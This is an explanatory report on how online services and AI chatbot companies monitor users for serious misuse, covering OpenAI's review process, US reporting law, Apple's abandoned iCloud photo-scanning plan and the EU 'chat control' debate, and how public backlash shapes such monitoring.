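# When safety monitoring is seen as surveillance: public backlash and the pressure on AI developers to weaken misuse oversight

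## What is safety monitoring, and when is it called surveillance?

Safety monitoring is the inspection, by software or staff, of what people do with an online service in order to find and stop serious misuse such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), planned violence or cyberattacks. Email providers, photo storage services, social networks and AI chatbot companies all do some of it. Surveillance is the systematic watching of people by someone with power over them, and critics often apply the word to safety monitoring. The literal definition fits much of the practice, because a company that runs software over every conversation and can close an account or call the police is watching systematically and has power over its users. Defenders reply that a program scoring a message is not watching anyone in a sense that matters until a person reads the result.

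Whether people call a measure safety monitoring or surveillance has consequences for the company. A company that faces backlash, meaning organised or widespread public objection to a measure, can lose trust, customers, staff goodwill and political favour. From Apple's photo-scanning plan of 2021 to the AI models of 2025 and 2026, it remains an open question whether such losses lead developers to monitor less, more quietly, or better.

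### One flagged conversation

Suppose a man spends three evenings asking a chatbot about the building where he used to work. He asks when security guards usually change shifts, then how people buy guns without a background check, and on the third night he writes that his old manager will be sorry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its procedure for such cases in some detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), and we can follow the man's case through it.

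OpenAI first uses software to look for misuse, including classifiers, which are models that score text or images for signs of a particular kind of misuse, along with reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known illegal files. The question about guards would look harmless on its own. OpenAI says more generally that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several.

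Companies have people review flagged conversations because dangerous ones are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags. Suppose that 100 of ten million conversations are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A company that called the police on the flag alone would be wrong nearly every time. Reviewers therefore check the flags first, which means they spend most of their day reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless conversations but miss more dangerous ones.

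OpenAI's reviewers read the conversation around a flagged message and look at the account's behaviour over time, because a novelist plotting a thriller might ask much the same questions as someone planning violence. OpenAI says that reviewers have limited access to user information, work on secure systems and are subject to confidentiality requirements. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer study, or find a breach of the rules. Many services respond to a lesser breach with a warning. OpenAI has a zero-tolerance policy on help with violence. It aims to close the account at once, and it may ban the same person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal, and OpenAI reviews the appeal. Most cases end without involving anyone other than the company and the user.

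A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. When a company reports a user to law enforcement without being asked, this is called a police referral. OpenAI can make one even if the user has not specified a target, a weapon and a time. It deliberately keeps its criteria flexible because people planning violence may not discuss all three with a chatbot.

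People who want more monitoring criticize that flexibility. On 3 December 2026, a group of 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, asking them to have humans review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats. *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, noted that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account, since the company does refer users but decides for itself when a case meets the threshold.

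### What differs from one system to another

Other services have similar stages but set them up differently, starting with where the check runs. An ordinary chatbot processes each message on the company's computers to answer it, so the company can inspect the text there. A company that runs a messaging app may be unable to do this. WhatsApp and Signal, for example, use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message.

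Hash matching is the narrowest kind of check. Software reduces a file to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal files, without having to interpret the content. Fingerprints designed to survive resizing or recompression can occasionally match an innocent image, and the method cannot detect images that have not been listed. For new images, and for nearly all text, a company needs a classifier, which can only estimate whether the content is prohibited.

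Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own phone or computer before it is encrypted or uploaded. In *When PETs misbehave*, a paper on how privacy-enhancing technologies can erode privacy, Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) argue that legislators turned to this technique, which leaves encryption technically intact, after efforts to weaken encryption failed, partly because of warnings from security experts and opposition from privacy activists. Supporters say it benefits both privacy and security because lawful content never leaves the device. Critics worry that somebody could extend the list of material it scans for from CSAM to other content without changing anything else in the system.

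An AI provider can check a conversation for misuse without storing it, but then nobody can go back and investigate a pattern spread over several days. Data retention, which means keeping users' prompts and the model's outputs for a set time, makes such an investigation possible. It also creates an archive that hackers can steal and courts can demand. Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the provider does not store their prompts or outputs.

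A company can also give different people different levels of access to what it monitors. Under OpenAI's rules for teenagers, parents who link their account to their child's cannot read the conversations. In rare cases, when software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the parents may receive a notice containing only what they need to support the child's safety.

The trigger for action also varies, from a match with a known file or a score above a threshold to a complaint from another user or a court order. Unlike a court order, which concerns one suspect, a classifier has to score everyone. Companies also differ in what they tell the user. OpenAI lets people it has banned appeal, but its account of the process doesn't mention notifying people whose conversations a reviewer reads and then dismisses. In the invented figures above, these people are the great majority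 of those whose conversations staff read.

### Privacy as the right flow of information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can help explain what, if anything, is wrong with a reviewer opening one of those conversations. She argues that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, not on whether it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the nurse to know about it, but it would violate the patient's privacy if the same information reached their employer.

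*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five parameters the theory uses to describe a flow of information: the type of data, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. A change in any of them can break the norm.

In the case of the man and his old workplace, the data, the subject and the sender stay the same, but the recipient changes from a program that answers questions to a reviewer and perhaps a police officer. The transmission principle also changes, from "in order to get an answer" to "because software scored it as dangerous". Whether this breaks a norm depends on which older setting people think a chatbot resembles. Someone who uses it as a diary may feel that a stranger has read their diary. Someone else may compare it to a shop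 counter, where a clerk who overheard a customer talk of shooting his manager would call the police and nobody would blame the clerk. A therapist's office is in between, since therapists keep confidences but in many American states may or must break them over a serious threat. Chatbots are too new to have a settled norm of their own, which is a large part of why people can see the same procedure as either protection or spying.

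Client-side scanning conflicts with a much firmer norm. In liberal societies, Balsa and Shvartzshnaider observe, police must persuade a judge before they can tap a suspect's communications, so the transmission principle is "with a warrant". Client-side scanning has no such requirement. Software examines every device without any evidence against its owner, and a match triggers a report to law enforcement. Even when the scanner finds nothing, they add, the government can infer that the owner holds nothing on the list, so information flows about everybody. This is why they endorse other researchers' description of the technique as "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed".

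The objection about silence seems weaker than the one about the missing warrant. Nearly every device would be silent, so silence reveals very little about any one person. The missing warrant is a serious objection, especially when a government has ordered the scanning. When a company chooses to scan on its own, the comparison to a wiretap is disputable.

Within the theory, a broken norm is only what Balsa and Shvartzshnaider call a *prima facie* violation. They point out that the framework is biased towards established norms, some of which may deserve to be broken. Further analysis has to establish who gains and who loses from the new flow, which moral, social and political values are at stake, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. At this stage, a child-protection charity and a civil-liberties group can agree on every technical fact about a scanner and still disagree about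 whether it is justified. The charity is thinking of the children in the pictures, while the civil-liberties group is thinking of people who give up lawful speech or searches because they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Framing, which means presenting the same facts so that one aspect stands out, works largely by determining which of these people the audience thinks about first.

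### What American law requires

Federal law in the United States leaves most of these choices to the companies. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report an apparent CSAM offence to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), as soon as reasonably possible after it obtains "actual knowledge" of the offence. In 2024 Congress added child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors to what providers must report, raised the fines, and extended the time that providers must preserve reported content from 90 days to a year. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a plain-language summary, gives the current maximum fine for a company with at least 100 million monthly users as $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and $1 million for a later one.

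But the duty to report applies only once a company has knowledge of an offence. Under the section's express terms, companies do not have to monitor users or their communications, or "search, screen, or scan" for offences. A company can therefore stop looking for CSAM, and so have less to report, without violating this section.

Whether scanning is voluntary also matters under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government and its agents. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the internet company AOL had not become a government agent by scanning email and reporting what it found. A legal duty to scan would put that reasoning at risk, along with prosecutions that rest on companies' reports. Disclosure to the police is also mostly voluntary. The Stored Communications Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2010), lists when a provider *may* share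 the contents of messages, including in reports to NCMEC and some disclosures to law enforcement.

States have begun to change this default for AI chatbots in one respect. By September 2026, twelve had passed laws on "companion" chatbots, roughly those that can keep up a relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Several extend these requirements to other dangers, including violence to others. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. An operator cannot detect such statements without inspecting what users write, so some monitoring has become compulsory. But the prescribed response is help for the user, and the paper lists no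 duty to inform the police or to scan for CSAM.

California has since gone further for children with a statute that Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of its obligations begin in July 2027. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Operators must also determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, which may mean collecting more information about adults. Eichen and Leong expect the law to reach some general-purpose chatbots, because it covers systems based on what they can do, not how companies market them.

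More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in the year. Congress has moved more slowly. A Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals in August, some of them aimed at chatbots, but the House had already passed a rival package that several senators dismissed as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On 30 November the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harms to children, and that companies can quietly walk back their voluntary commitments. The group is campaigning for such a law and has reason to stress the gap, but the U.S. Code supports its claim on CSAM, at least. In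 the Code as it stood after Public Law 119-99, the latest amendment to the reporting section, from December 2025, concerned the data that accompany a report and created no duty to search.

### Five responses to backlash

Because so much monitoring is voluntary, a company under criticism can largely choose what to do with it, and has five basic options.

- *Withdraw*: the company cancels the measure, before or after launch.
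- *Weaken*: it keeps the measure and has it do less, for instance by raising the threshold for a flag, covering fewer kinds of misuse or employing fewer reviewers.
- *Make less visible*: it leaves the check running and discloses less about it, through vaguer policies or by ending its transparency report, the regular publication of figures on enforcement and on government requests for data.
- *Redesign*: it changes how the check works in order to meet the objection while still pursuing the same misuse, perhaps by restricting who can read flagged material or by notifying users.
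- *Keep and expand*: it holds its course or monitors more, sometimes because the louder complaint is that it did too little.

These categories are often hard to tell apart in practice. A company that cuts its retention period from a year to a month may have redesigned its monitoring or weakened it, depending on how much misuse it still catches, and outsiders seldom have the figures to judge which. Concealment is even harder to document because it leaves little trace when it succeeds, so the public record probably understates how often it happens. Timing can also mislead, since a company that drops a measure a month after an outcry may be responding to the outcry, a lawsuit, a new law or the cost of paying reviewers.

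## Why did Apple drop its plan to scan photos for child abuse images?

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud. It postponed the plan four weeks later and cancelled it in December 2022 without ever switching it on. The outcry in August 2021 very probably caused the postponement. The cancellation is harder to explain because Apple was by then also introducing end-to-end encryption for the same photos, and the reasons it eventually gave were objections it had rejected at the start.

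### How the scan would have worked

Other companies that scan stored photos for CSAM generally do so on their own servers, where their software can read every picture. Apple wanted to learn nothing about a customer's photos unless the customer had a collection of known abuse images. *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the technical summary Apple released with its announcement, explains the method.

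Apple would get a list of fingerprints of child abuse images from NCMEC and other child-safety organisations. Apple, unlike NCMEC, may not legally hold such images, so it could not check which images the fingerprints came from. In a security review, Apple (2021) promised to use only fingerprints that at least two organisations, working under different governments, had submitted independently, so that a single government could not add a picture of a protest by pressuring one organisation. Apple would then scramble the list to make it unreadable and include it in the operating system of every iPhone.

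Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would use a program called NeuralHash to compute a number that served as the photo's fingerprint. Like any hash matching, this would miss new photos of abuse, but it also wouldn't flag a parent's photo of a child in the bath.

The phone would compare the number with the scrambled list by private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that finds what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The phone would not be able to read the result. It would put the result, the number and a low-resolution copy of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload it with the photo.

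Apple's servers could open a voucher only if the photo matched the list and the account had enough matches, a threshold that Apple expected to set at 30. Apple enforced the threshold with secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces and requires enough of them to rebuild it. Each matching photo supplied one piece. Below the threshold, Apple could not even count the matches, because phones would mix in dummy vouchers.

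Apple's servers would then recheck those photos with a second fingerprinting method, and an Apple employee would look at the low-resolution copies. If the copies showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year. It had compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, at which someone with a million photos would have about one false match. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, the chance of 30 false matches reaches one in a trillion only in a library of five to six million photos.

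That arithmetic depends on assumptions that may not hold. The research group Open Privacy, in *ftpsi parameters*, objected that outsiders knew nothing about the photos in Apple's test, and that a general method for comparing images may not perform the same on every kind of image. One person's photos also tend to resemble each other, so errors may cluster. The calculation covers only accidental matches. To catch images made deliberately to cause a false match, Apple relied on the second fingerprint and the human reviewer.

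The scan would have covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos or already stored there. If a customer turned iCloud Photos off, the phone would not have fingerprinted any photos. Apple considered this a firm limit, but critics thought the company could change it later.

### Four weeks of objections

Apple announced the photo scan together with Communication Safety and new guidance in Siri and search for people who wanted to report CSAM or who went looking for it. Communication Safety was a feature for children's accounts in the Messages app. It used a classifier on the child's phone to detect sexually explicit pictures, blurred them and warned the child. If the child was under 13 and the parents had opted in, the feature would also notify the parents when the child chose to view or send the picture anyway. It did not send reports to Apple or the police.

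The two features shared little beyond their purpose and launch date, but much of the early commentary treated them as one. *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, called both a "backdoor", meaning a deliberate way around a system's security. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, blamed the joint launch for the confusion. In an interview reported on 13 August by MacRumors in *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021), he said people had connected the features and "got very scared" about their messages.

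By then the critics had organised. *An Open Letter Against Apple's Privacy-Invasive Content Scanning Technology* warned that every iPhone could end up continuously scanning photos and messages for anything objectionable. The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology companies, counted more than 7,500 signatures. It also reported that NCMEC called the plan "a game changer" and that Senator Richard Blumenthal praised it as bold. In a leaked memo, NCMEC dismissed the critics as the "screeching voices of the minority", which probably made it harder for Apple to persuade them that it had heard their concerns.

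Not all child-safety groups were fully satisfied either. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Apple's Curate's Egg*, Fairbrother (2021) broadly welcomed the plan on behalf of the SafeToNet Foundation, but complained that the cryptography Apple had added to reassure privacy advocates would hide important information about offenders from the police.

Apple published its security review on 13 August to address fears that governments would use the scan for mass surveillance, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. The following week, researchers reported collisions, in which NeuralHash gave two different images the same fingerprint. The review had allowed for such false matches, but the reports damaged trust in a system that Apple had presented as almost error-free.

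On 19 August about 90 civil-liberties and human-rights organisations wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The ACLU's *Coalition Letter to Apple* (2021) distinguished between the two features and objected to each for different reasons, which shows that confusion was only part of Apple's problem. The organisations feared that Communication Safety would endanger children with abusive parents, especially LGBTQ+ teenagers. They argued that once Apple could scan photos, governments would press it to look for images of protests or human rights abuses, or unflattering images of politicians. They also said that people who routinely upload their photos could not opt out. Those people could opt out by turning off iCloud Photos, but many would lose their usual way of backing up their iPhone pictures.

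Apple paused the plan on Friday 3 September, just before a long holiday weekend. It said that feedback "from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others" had persuaded it to take more time and make improvements. Rosenzweig (2021), who had already expressed doubts about the plan, took the timing as an admission of "a rather large public relations error" in *Apple Client-Side Scanning Takes A Pause*.

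Apple kept Communication Safety but redesigned it in response to the backlash. Before launching it in the United States in December 2021, Apple removed the notifications to parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed that change but called for more. Apple also replaced the phrase "sexually explicit" with "naked" in the warnings, as LGBTQ+ advocates had asked. By August 2023, Apple had turned the feature on by default for all child accounts, extended it to video and to other parts of the phone, and offered the technology to other companies' apps.

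### The argument over scanning on the device

The fullest case against the photo scan appeared six weeks after Apple postponed the plan. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) criticised client-side scanning in general and devoted a section to Apple's design. Fourteen security researchers wrote it, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two founders of modern cryptography.

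When a company scans only its servers, customers can keep files private by leaving them on their phones. The researchers argued that a scanner on the phone removes that protection because it can examine files the owner never meant to share. Apple's scanner would look only at photos on their way to iCloud, but the researchers thought a small change to the software would make it report other photos too. They compared it with antivirus software, which also searches a device but does so for the owner's benefit, whereas Apple's scanner would work against the owner.

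The researchers also argued that the scanning would expand, since the technique is not limited to child abuse or to still images. European officials were already discussing its use against terrorism and organised crime, and the researchers expected copyright owners to go to court to get the same kind of scanning. The public would also find it hard to check what a scanner was looking for, because nobody can lawfully publish a collection of abuse images.

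Apple said it would refuse such demands, but the researchers pointed to its record. Apple had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company. In September 2021, while the scan was on hold, it had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. The rule about two governments would not help if the governments cooperated, and the researchers asked what Apple would do with a list of fingerprints from Russia and Belarus.

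This seems the strongest part of the case because it rests on what Apple had done, not on guesses about technology. It is easier to refuse to build something than to refuse to add an entry to a list, which weakens the objection that a government able to force Apple to misuse a scanner could also force it to build one. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) cited the company's past refusals of government demands as proof that it would refuse again. But those were demands "to build and deploy" changes that weakened privacy, and with the scanner in place, Apple would already have done the building.

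The researchers praised Apple for publishing the design before launch so that others could test it, and said the company had used some of the best people in the field. But they concluded that even these people had failed to produce a trustworthy system, and that others were unlikely to succeed.

Two British officials replied the next summer in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022). Ian Levy was technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson was technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the centre's parent intelligence agency. They wrote in their own names and said that the paper was not government policy. They thought the debate had focused too much on offenders sharing known images, and described seven kinds of online abuse that differ in who does what to whom. These include offenders trading pictures and strangers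 grooming children, and a list of known images often does little against grooming.

Levy and Robinson used these distinctions to answer three objections that researchers had raised to Apple's design. The first was that people could create harmless images that set off the scanner. Levy and Robinson replied that this matters only if it leads to harm, and that several independent checks stand between a match and the police. The second was that users could disable the scanner on their own phones. Levy and Robinson agreed that offenders might, but said a child who is being groomed has no reason to. The third was that someone could secretly extend the list. They proposed that child-protection charities worldwide agree on one list, with cryptographic proof that every phone used it and private audits of its contents. They found no reason why companies could not scan safely on the device in many situations.

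The proposal for the list protects well against secret additions, but less well against a government that passes a law openly demanding them, which was the danger that most worried the signatories of the coalition letter. Levy and Robinson conceded that the legal and policy problems were probably harder than the technical ones, but believed people could solve them. Both papers accept that a company can build a scanner that looks only for CSAM. Their main disagreement is over whether institutions would keep it that way for twenty years.

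Levy and Robinson also suggested a design that avoids most of the objections. A language model on the phone would check messages for signs of grooming, warn the child and suggest reporting the conversation. Nothing would leave the phone unless the child agreed. Communication Safety, the part of the plan that Apple kept, worked on much the same principle.

### Apple's change of mind

Apple cancelled the photo scan in December 2022, on the day it made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud Photos. In a statement printed in full in MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos*, Apple said that companies did not need to comb through personal data to protect children. It explained its decision more fully only in August 2023, when a new campaign group, the Heat Initiative, asked it to revive the plan. In reply, Apple (2023) took positions very close to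 those of its former critics.

| Issue | Apple in August 2021 | Apple in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for other material | The design prevents it. | Scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". |
| Pressure from governments | Apple has refused such demands and will keep refusing. | A system for one government could lead to demands from others, covering new types of data. |
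| Innocent family photos | Only known images match, so bath photos are safe. | Scanning on other platforms has harmed parents who shared normal pictures of their babies. |
| Security of stored photos | The scan protects privacy better than scanning on servers. | Scanning stored data would give thieves new ways in. |

The first two rows show that Apple reversed its position, although neither the technology nor the governments had changed much in two years. Apple may simply have come to agree with its critics. It said it had consulted child-safety advocates, human-rights organisations and security experts, and had considered scanning "from virtually every angle".

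The other two reasons are less convincing, because they apply to systems that Apple had not proposed. A classifier that looks for nudity can mistake a parent's photo for abuse, but, as Apple itself said in 2021, a tool that recognises only listed images and needs about 30 matches to flag an account would almost never do so. Apple's warning about "scanning every user's privately stored iCloud content" describes what other companies do on their servers, which the 2021 design had tried to avoid. The letter is a good defence of not scanning at all, but it only partly explains why Apple dropped this plan.

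### Pressure from the other side

The Heat Initiative asked Apple to detect, report and remove CSAM in iCloud, and to give users a proper way to report it. The group's chief executive, Sarah Gardner, wrote that Apple had "quietly killed" a plan that showed privacy and child safety could coexist. She had worked at Thorn, a non-profit that builds a CSAM detection product, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023). Apple replied the next day. It then gave the whole exchange to *Wired* before the campaign began, which Pixel Envy thought unusual for the company.

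Campaigners often cite the number of reports each company makes to NCMEC. In 2023, Apple made 267, Google about 1.47 million, and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, about 30.6 million. Since a company has to report only what it knows about, the gap mainly reflects how hard each company looks and does not measure how much CSAM iCloud holds. Social networks also generate reports that private storage does not, because people share shocking images out of disgust or as a joke. Levy and Robinson thought this explained many of the 29.4 million reports NCMEC received in 2021.

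Large numbers of reports do lead to some protection. In the same year, by Levy and Robinson's count, Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 to local police. British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences and safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson could not say how many of these outcomes began with a company's report, so nobody can calculate from their figures how much protection was lost when Apple dropped its plan, but some probably was.

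Two people whose childhood abuse had been photographed sued Apple as "Amy" and "Jessica", hoping to represent other victims. They accused the company of failing to limit the spread of such images on iCloud. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* explained that the cancelled scan was central to their case. Apple had designed and announced the scan, which gave the plaintiffs evidence that the company could have done more.

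The plaintiffs lost in July 2026, when Judge Noël Wise ruled that Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what users post, covered Apple's conduct. She said that no existing law requires companies to look for CSAM and that it was up to lawmakers to change that. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiffs cannot refile the case, and their lawyers were considering their options. Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures* reported that the judge said the victims "deserve better" and called on both Apple and lawmakers to act. *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes her as adding that her order did not depend on whether Apple's decisions had contributed to the plaintiffs'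 injuries.

West Virginia has also sued Apple. In February 2026, Attorney General J.B. McCuskey filed what he called the first government lawsuit of its kind, accusing Apple of knowingly letting people store and distribute CSAM on iCloud. The complaint quotes a February 2020 message in which Apple's head of fraud called the company the "greatest platform for distributing child porn", according to The Record's *West Virginia sues Apple for alleged child sexual abuse material failures*. Apple responded by pointing to its protections for children against nude images, as Claims Journal's *West Virginia Sues Apple, Saying iCloud Distributed ‘Child Porn’* (2026) reported.

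West Virginia's lawyers call Apple's encryption a shield for offenders. They also argue that Apple misled consumers, because its privacy policy still said the company scanned uploads for illegal material after it had abandoned the detection tools. State AG Report's *West Virginia Sues Apple Over Alleged Rotten iCloud Practices* summarises these claims, along with others for negligence and public nuisance. Section 230 may be a weaker defence to the consumer claim, because that claim concerns what Apple told its customers rather than what users posted. *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal court returned the case to the state courts in July 2026. No court had yet decided whether Apple broke the law.

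West Virginia wants a court to order Apple to take reasonable measures against child abuse images. If the order required scanning, it would raise the Fourth Amendment problem with compulsory searches, and the state might get more reports but find them harder to use at trial.

### Bad publicity, technical flaws or encryption?

Bad publicity best explains why Apple postponed the plan. Apple defended it for four weeks with repeated clarifications, then postponed it when these failed to quiet the objections. Its statement listed customers and advocacy groups before researchers. Some Apple employees were also critical, according to MacRumors, so the plan was losing the company goodwill among its staff as well as its customers.

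Abelson and colleagues imply a more technical explanation when they praise Apple for delaying the launch after researchers had published attacks on NeuralHash. The attacks may well have contributed, but Apple could have improved NeuralHash and had never relied on it alone. *Crypto in Context*, a paper on how cryptographers evaluate such systems, notes that the security proofs went largely unquestioned. Apple produced no revised version in the fifteen months before it cancelled the plan, and its cancellation statement mentioned no flaw in the matching. Apple objected to companies searching personal data, an objection that would apply even if the matching worked perfectly.

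Encryption helps explain when Apple cancelled the plan more than why. Apple could have encrypted the photos and kept the scan, because the 2021 design did not require Apple to read the originals. Each voucher carried its own low-resolution copy, and Apple's servers would never receive a key to the original photos. Encryption only made ordinary scanning on Apple's servers impossible, and only for customers who turned it on. But if Apple had offered both encryption and a scanner, it would have had to explain why customers should trust the encryption despite the scanner, and the backlash of August 2021 had shown that they were likely to object.

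The backlash was probably the main reason Apple dropped the plan, partly because it embarrassed the company and partly because it raised good arguments. We can't tell from the public record how much each mattered. Apple doesn't seem to simply give in to whoever is loudest, since three years of campaigning and lawsuits by those who want scanning have not brought it back. Apple sells its products on privacy, so an accusation of spying hurts it more than it would hurt most companies. Declining to scan has brought bad headlines, but so far no court has ordered it to pay damages.

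## What happened when European governments proposed scanning messages?

Apple could cancel its scanner because nobody had ordered it to build one. In May 2022, while Apple's plan was still on hold, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to scan messages. The EU's governments argued over it for more than three years and dropped compulsory scanning in November 2025. Companies may still scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. They have twice gone several months without that exemption. Reports of child abuse linked to the EU fell by more than half the first time, but reports to the German police barely fell the second time because the largest companies carried on scanning.

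### Detection orders

Under the Commission's proposal, every company that stores content or carries messages in the EU would have to assess the risk of offenders using its service for child sexual abuse and reduce that risk, for example by stopping strangers from contacting children. If a national authority still saw a significant risk, it could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order. The order would require the company to search for abuse images for up to two years, or for grooming (an adult approaching a child online in order to abuse them) for up to one year. A new EU Centre would supply the digital fingerprints and other indicators to search with, and would check the companies' reports before passing them to the police.

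An order could cover known images, new images and grooming, so companies would need classifiers as well as hash matching. Looking for grooming requires analysing what people write to each other.

The proposal partly met Balsa and Shvartzshnaider's objection to searches without a warrant, since a judge might have to approve the order. But the judge would consider the risk posed by a service, not evidence against a person. Once the order took effect, software would check everybody who used the service, or the part of it named in the order.

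The Commission's proposal covered end-to-end encrypted services without banning the encryption itself. A service such as Signal could comply with a detection order only by scanning messages on users' devices or by giving up end-to-end encryption. This revived the dispute over Apple's plan, but the proposal worried critics more because an order could cover the text of private conversations and users could avoid it only by leaving the service.

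### "Chat control" or child protection

The proposal is officially a regulation "laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse", but opponents call it "chat control". Patrick Breyer, a German lawyer who sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party until 2024, did much to popularise the German word *Chatkontrolle*. He and other campaigners used it for both the temporary exemption and the 2022 proposal. *Kontrolle* often just means a check, as at a border, so the term sounds harsher in English than in German.

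The name "Chat Control" has spread well beyond the campaign. The Austrian daily Kurier used it, in quotation marks, in the headline of *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026), which reported on the exemption that lets Microsoft scan Outlook, Google scan Gmail and Meta scan Instagram. On a Swedish campaign site, Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026) uses the name for both laws and numbers them. The label doesn't mention children, and it groups a law that permits scanning with one that would compel it.

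The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and has them taken down, supports scanning and considers the nickname misleading. Its *EU Failure on Child Safety* describes detection as "a targeted process, not mass surveillance", because software flags only suspected abuse and nobody sees the rest. It also compares checks made before encryption to the malware detection that people already accept on their devices.

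Much of the disagreement is about what "targeted" means. The IWF means that the software looks for one kind of content. When the European Parliament demands targeted searches, it means that the authorities must first suspect a particular person. A program that checks every message on a service for known abuse images is targeted in the IWF's sense but not in Parliament's, so each side can accuse the other of misdescribing it without either having its facts wrong.

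### Three years without a majority

Parliament settled its position in November 2023. It wanted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to allow detection orders only as a last resort, with a time limit and a judicial authority's approval (anoni.net community, 2026, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*).

The member states' governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, took two years longer. A proposal of this kind needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has nearly a fifth of the population, so it needs only a few allies to block one. The country that chairs the Council, which changes every six months, generally avoids calling a vote it expects to lose, so the proposal was mostly defeated without a vote.

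In June 2024, Belgium withdrew a version that would have asked users to consent to the scanning of pictures, videos and links, and blocked those who refused from sending any. Hungary proposed a narrower text later that year but also failed to win a majority. Poland then proposed making scanning voluntary, but the governments that wanted mandatory scanning would not accept this. Denmark revived mandatory scanning in July 2025 and aimed for a vote in October. Signal threatened to leave the European market, Germany announced that it would not support scanning without suspicion, and Denmark dropped the mandatory part by the end of October.

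On 26 November 2025 the governments finally agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning, but this did not reassure critics. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a post on a technology blog, quotes a report that calls the new version an indirect system of pressure that would reward or penalise services according to whether they agreed to scan. The concern has some basis, because companies would still have to show that they had reduced the risk of abuse, and scanning is an obvious way to do so.

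The backlash probably did a good deal to end compulsory scanning. Germany's decisive refusal came during an intense public campaign. But governments also had a legal reason to hesitate, because the Council's own lawyers had warned in 2023 that general scanning of private messages was likely to breach fundamental rights. That warning also made the protest much harder to dismiss as hysteria.

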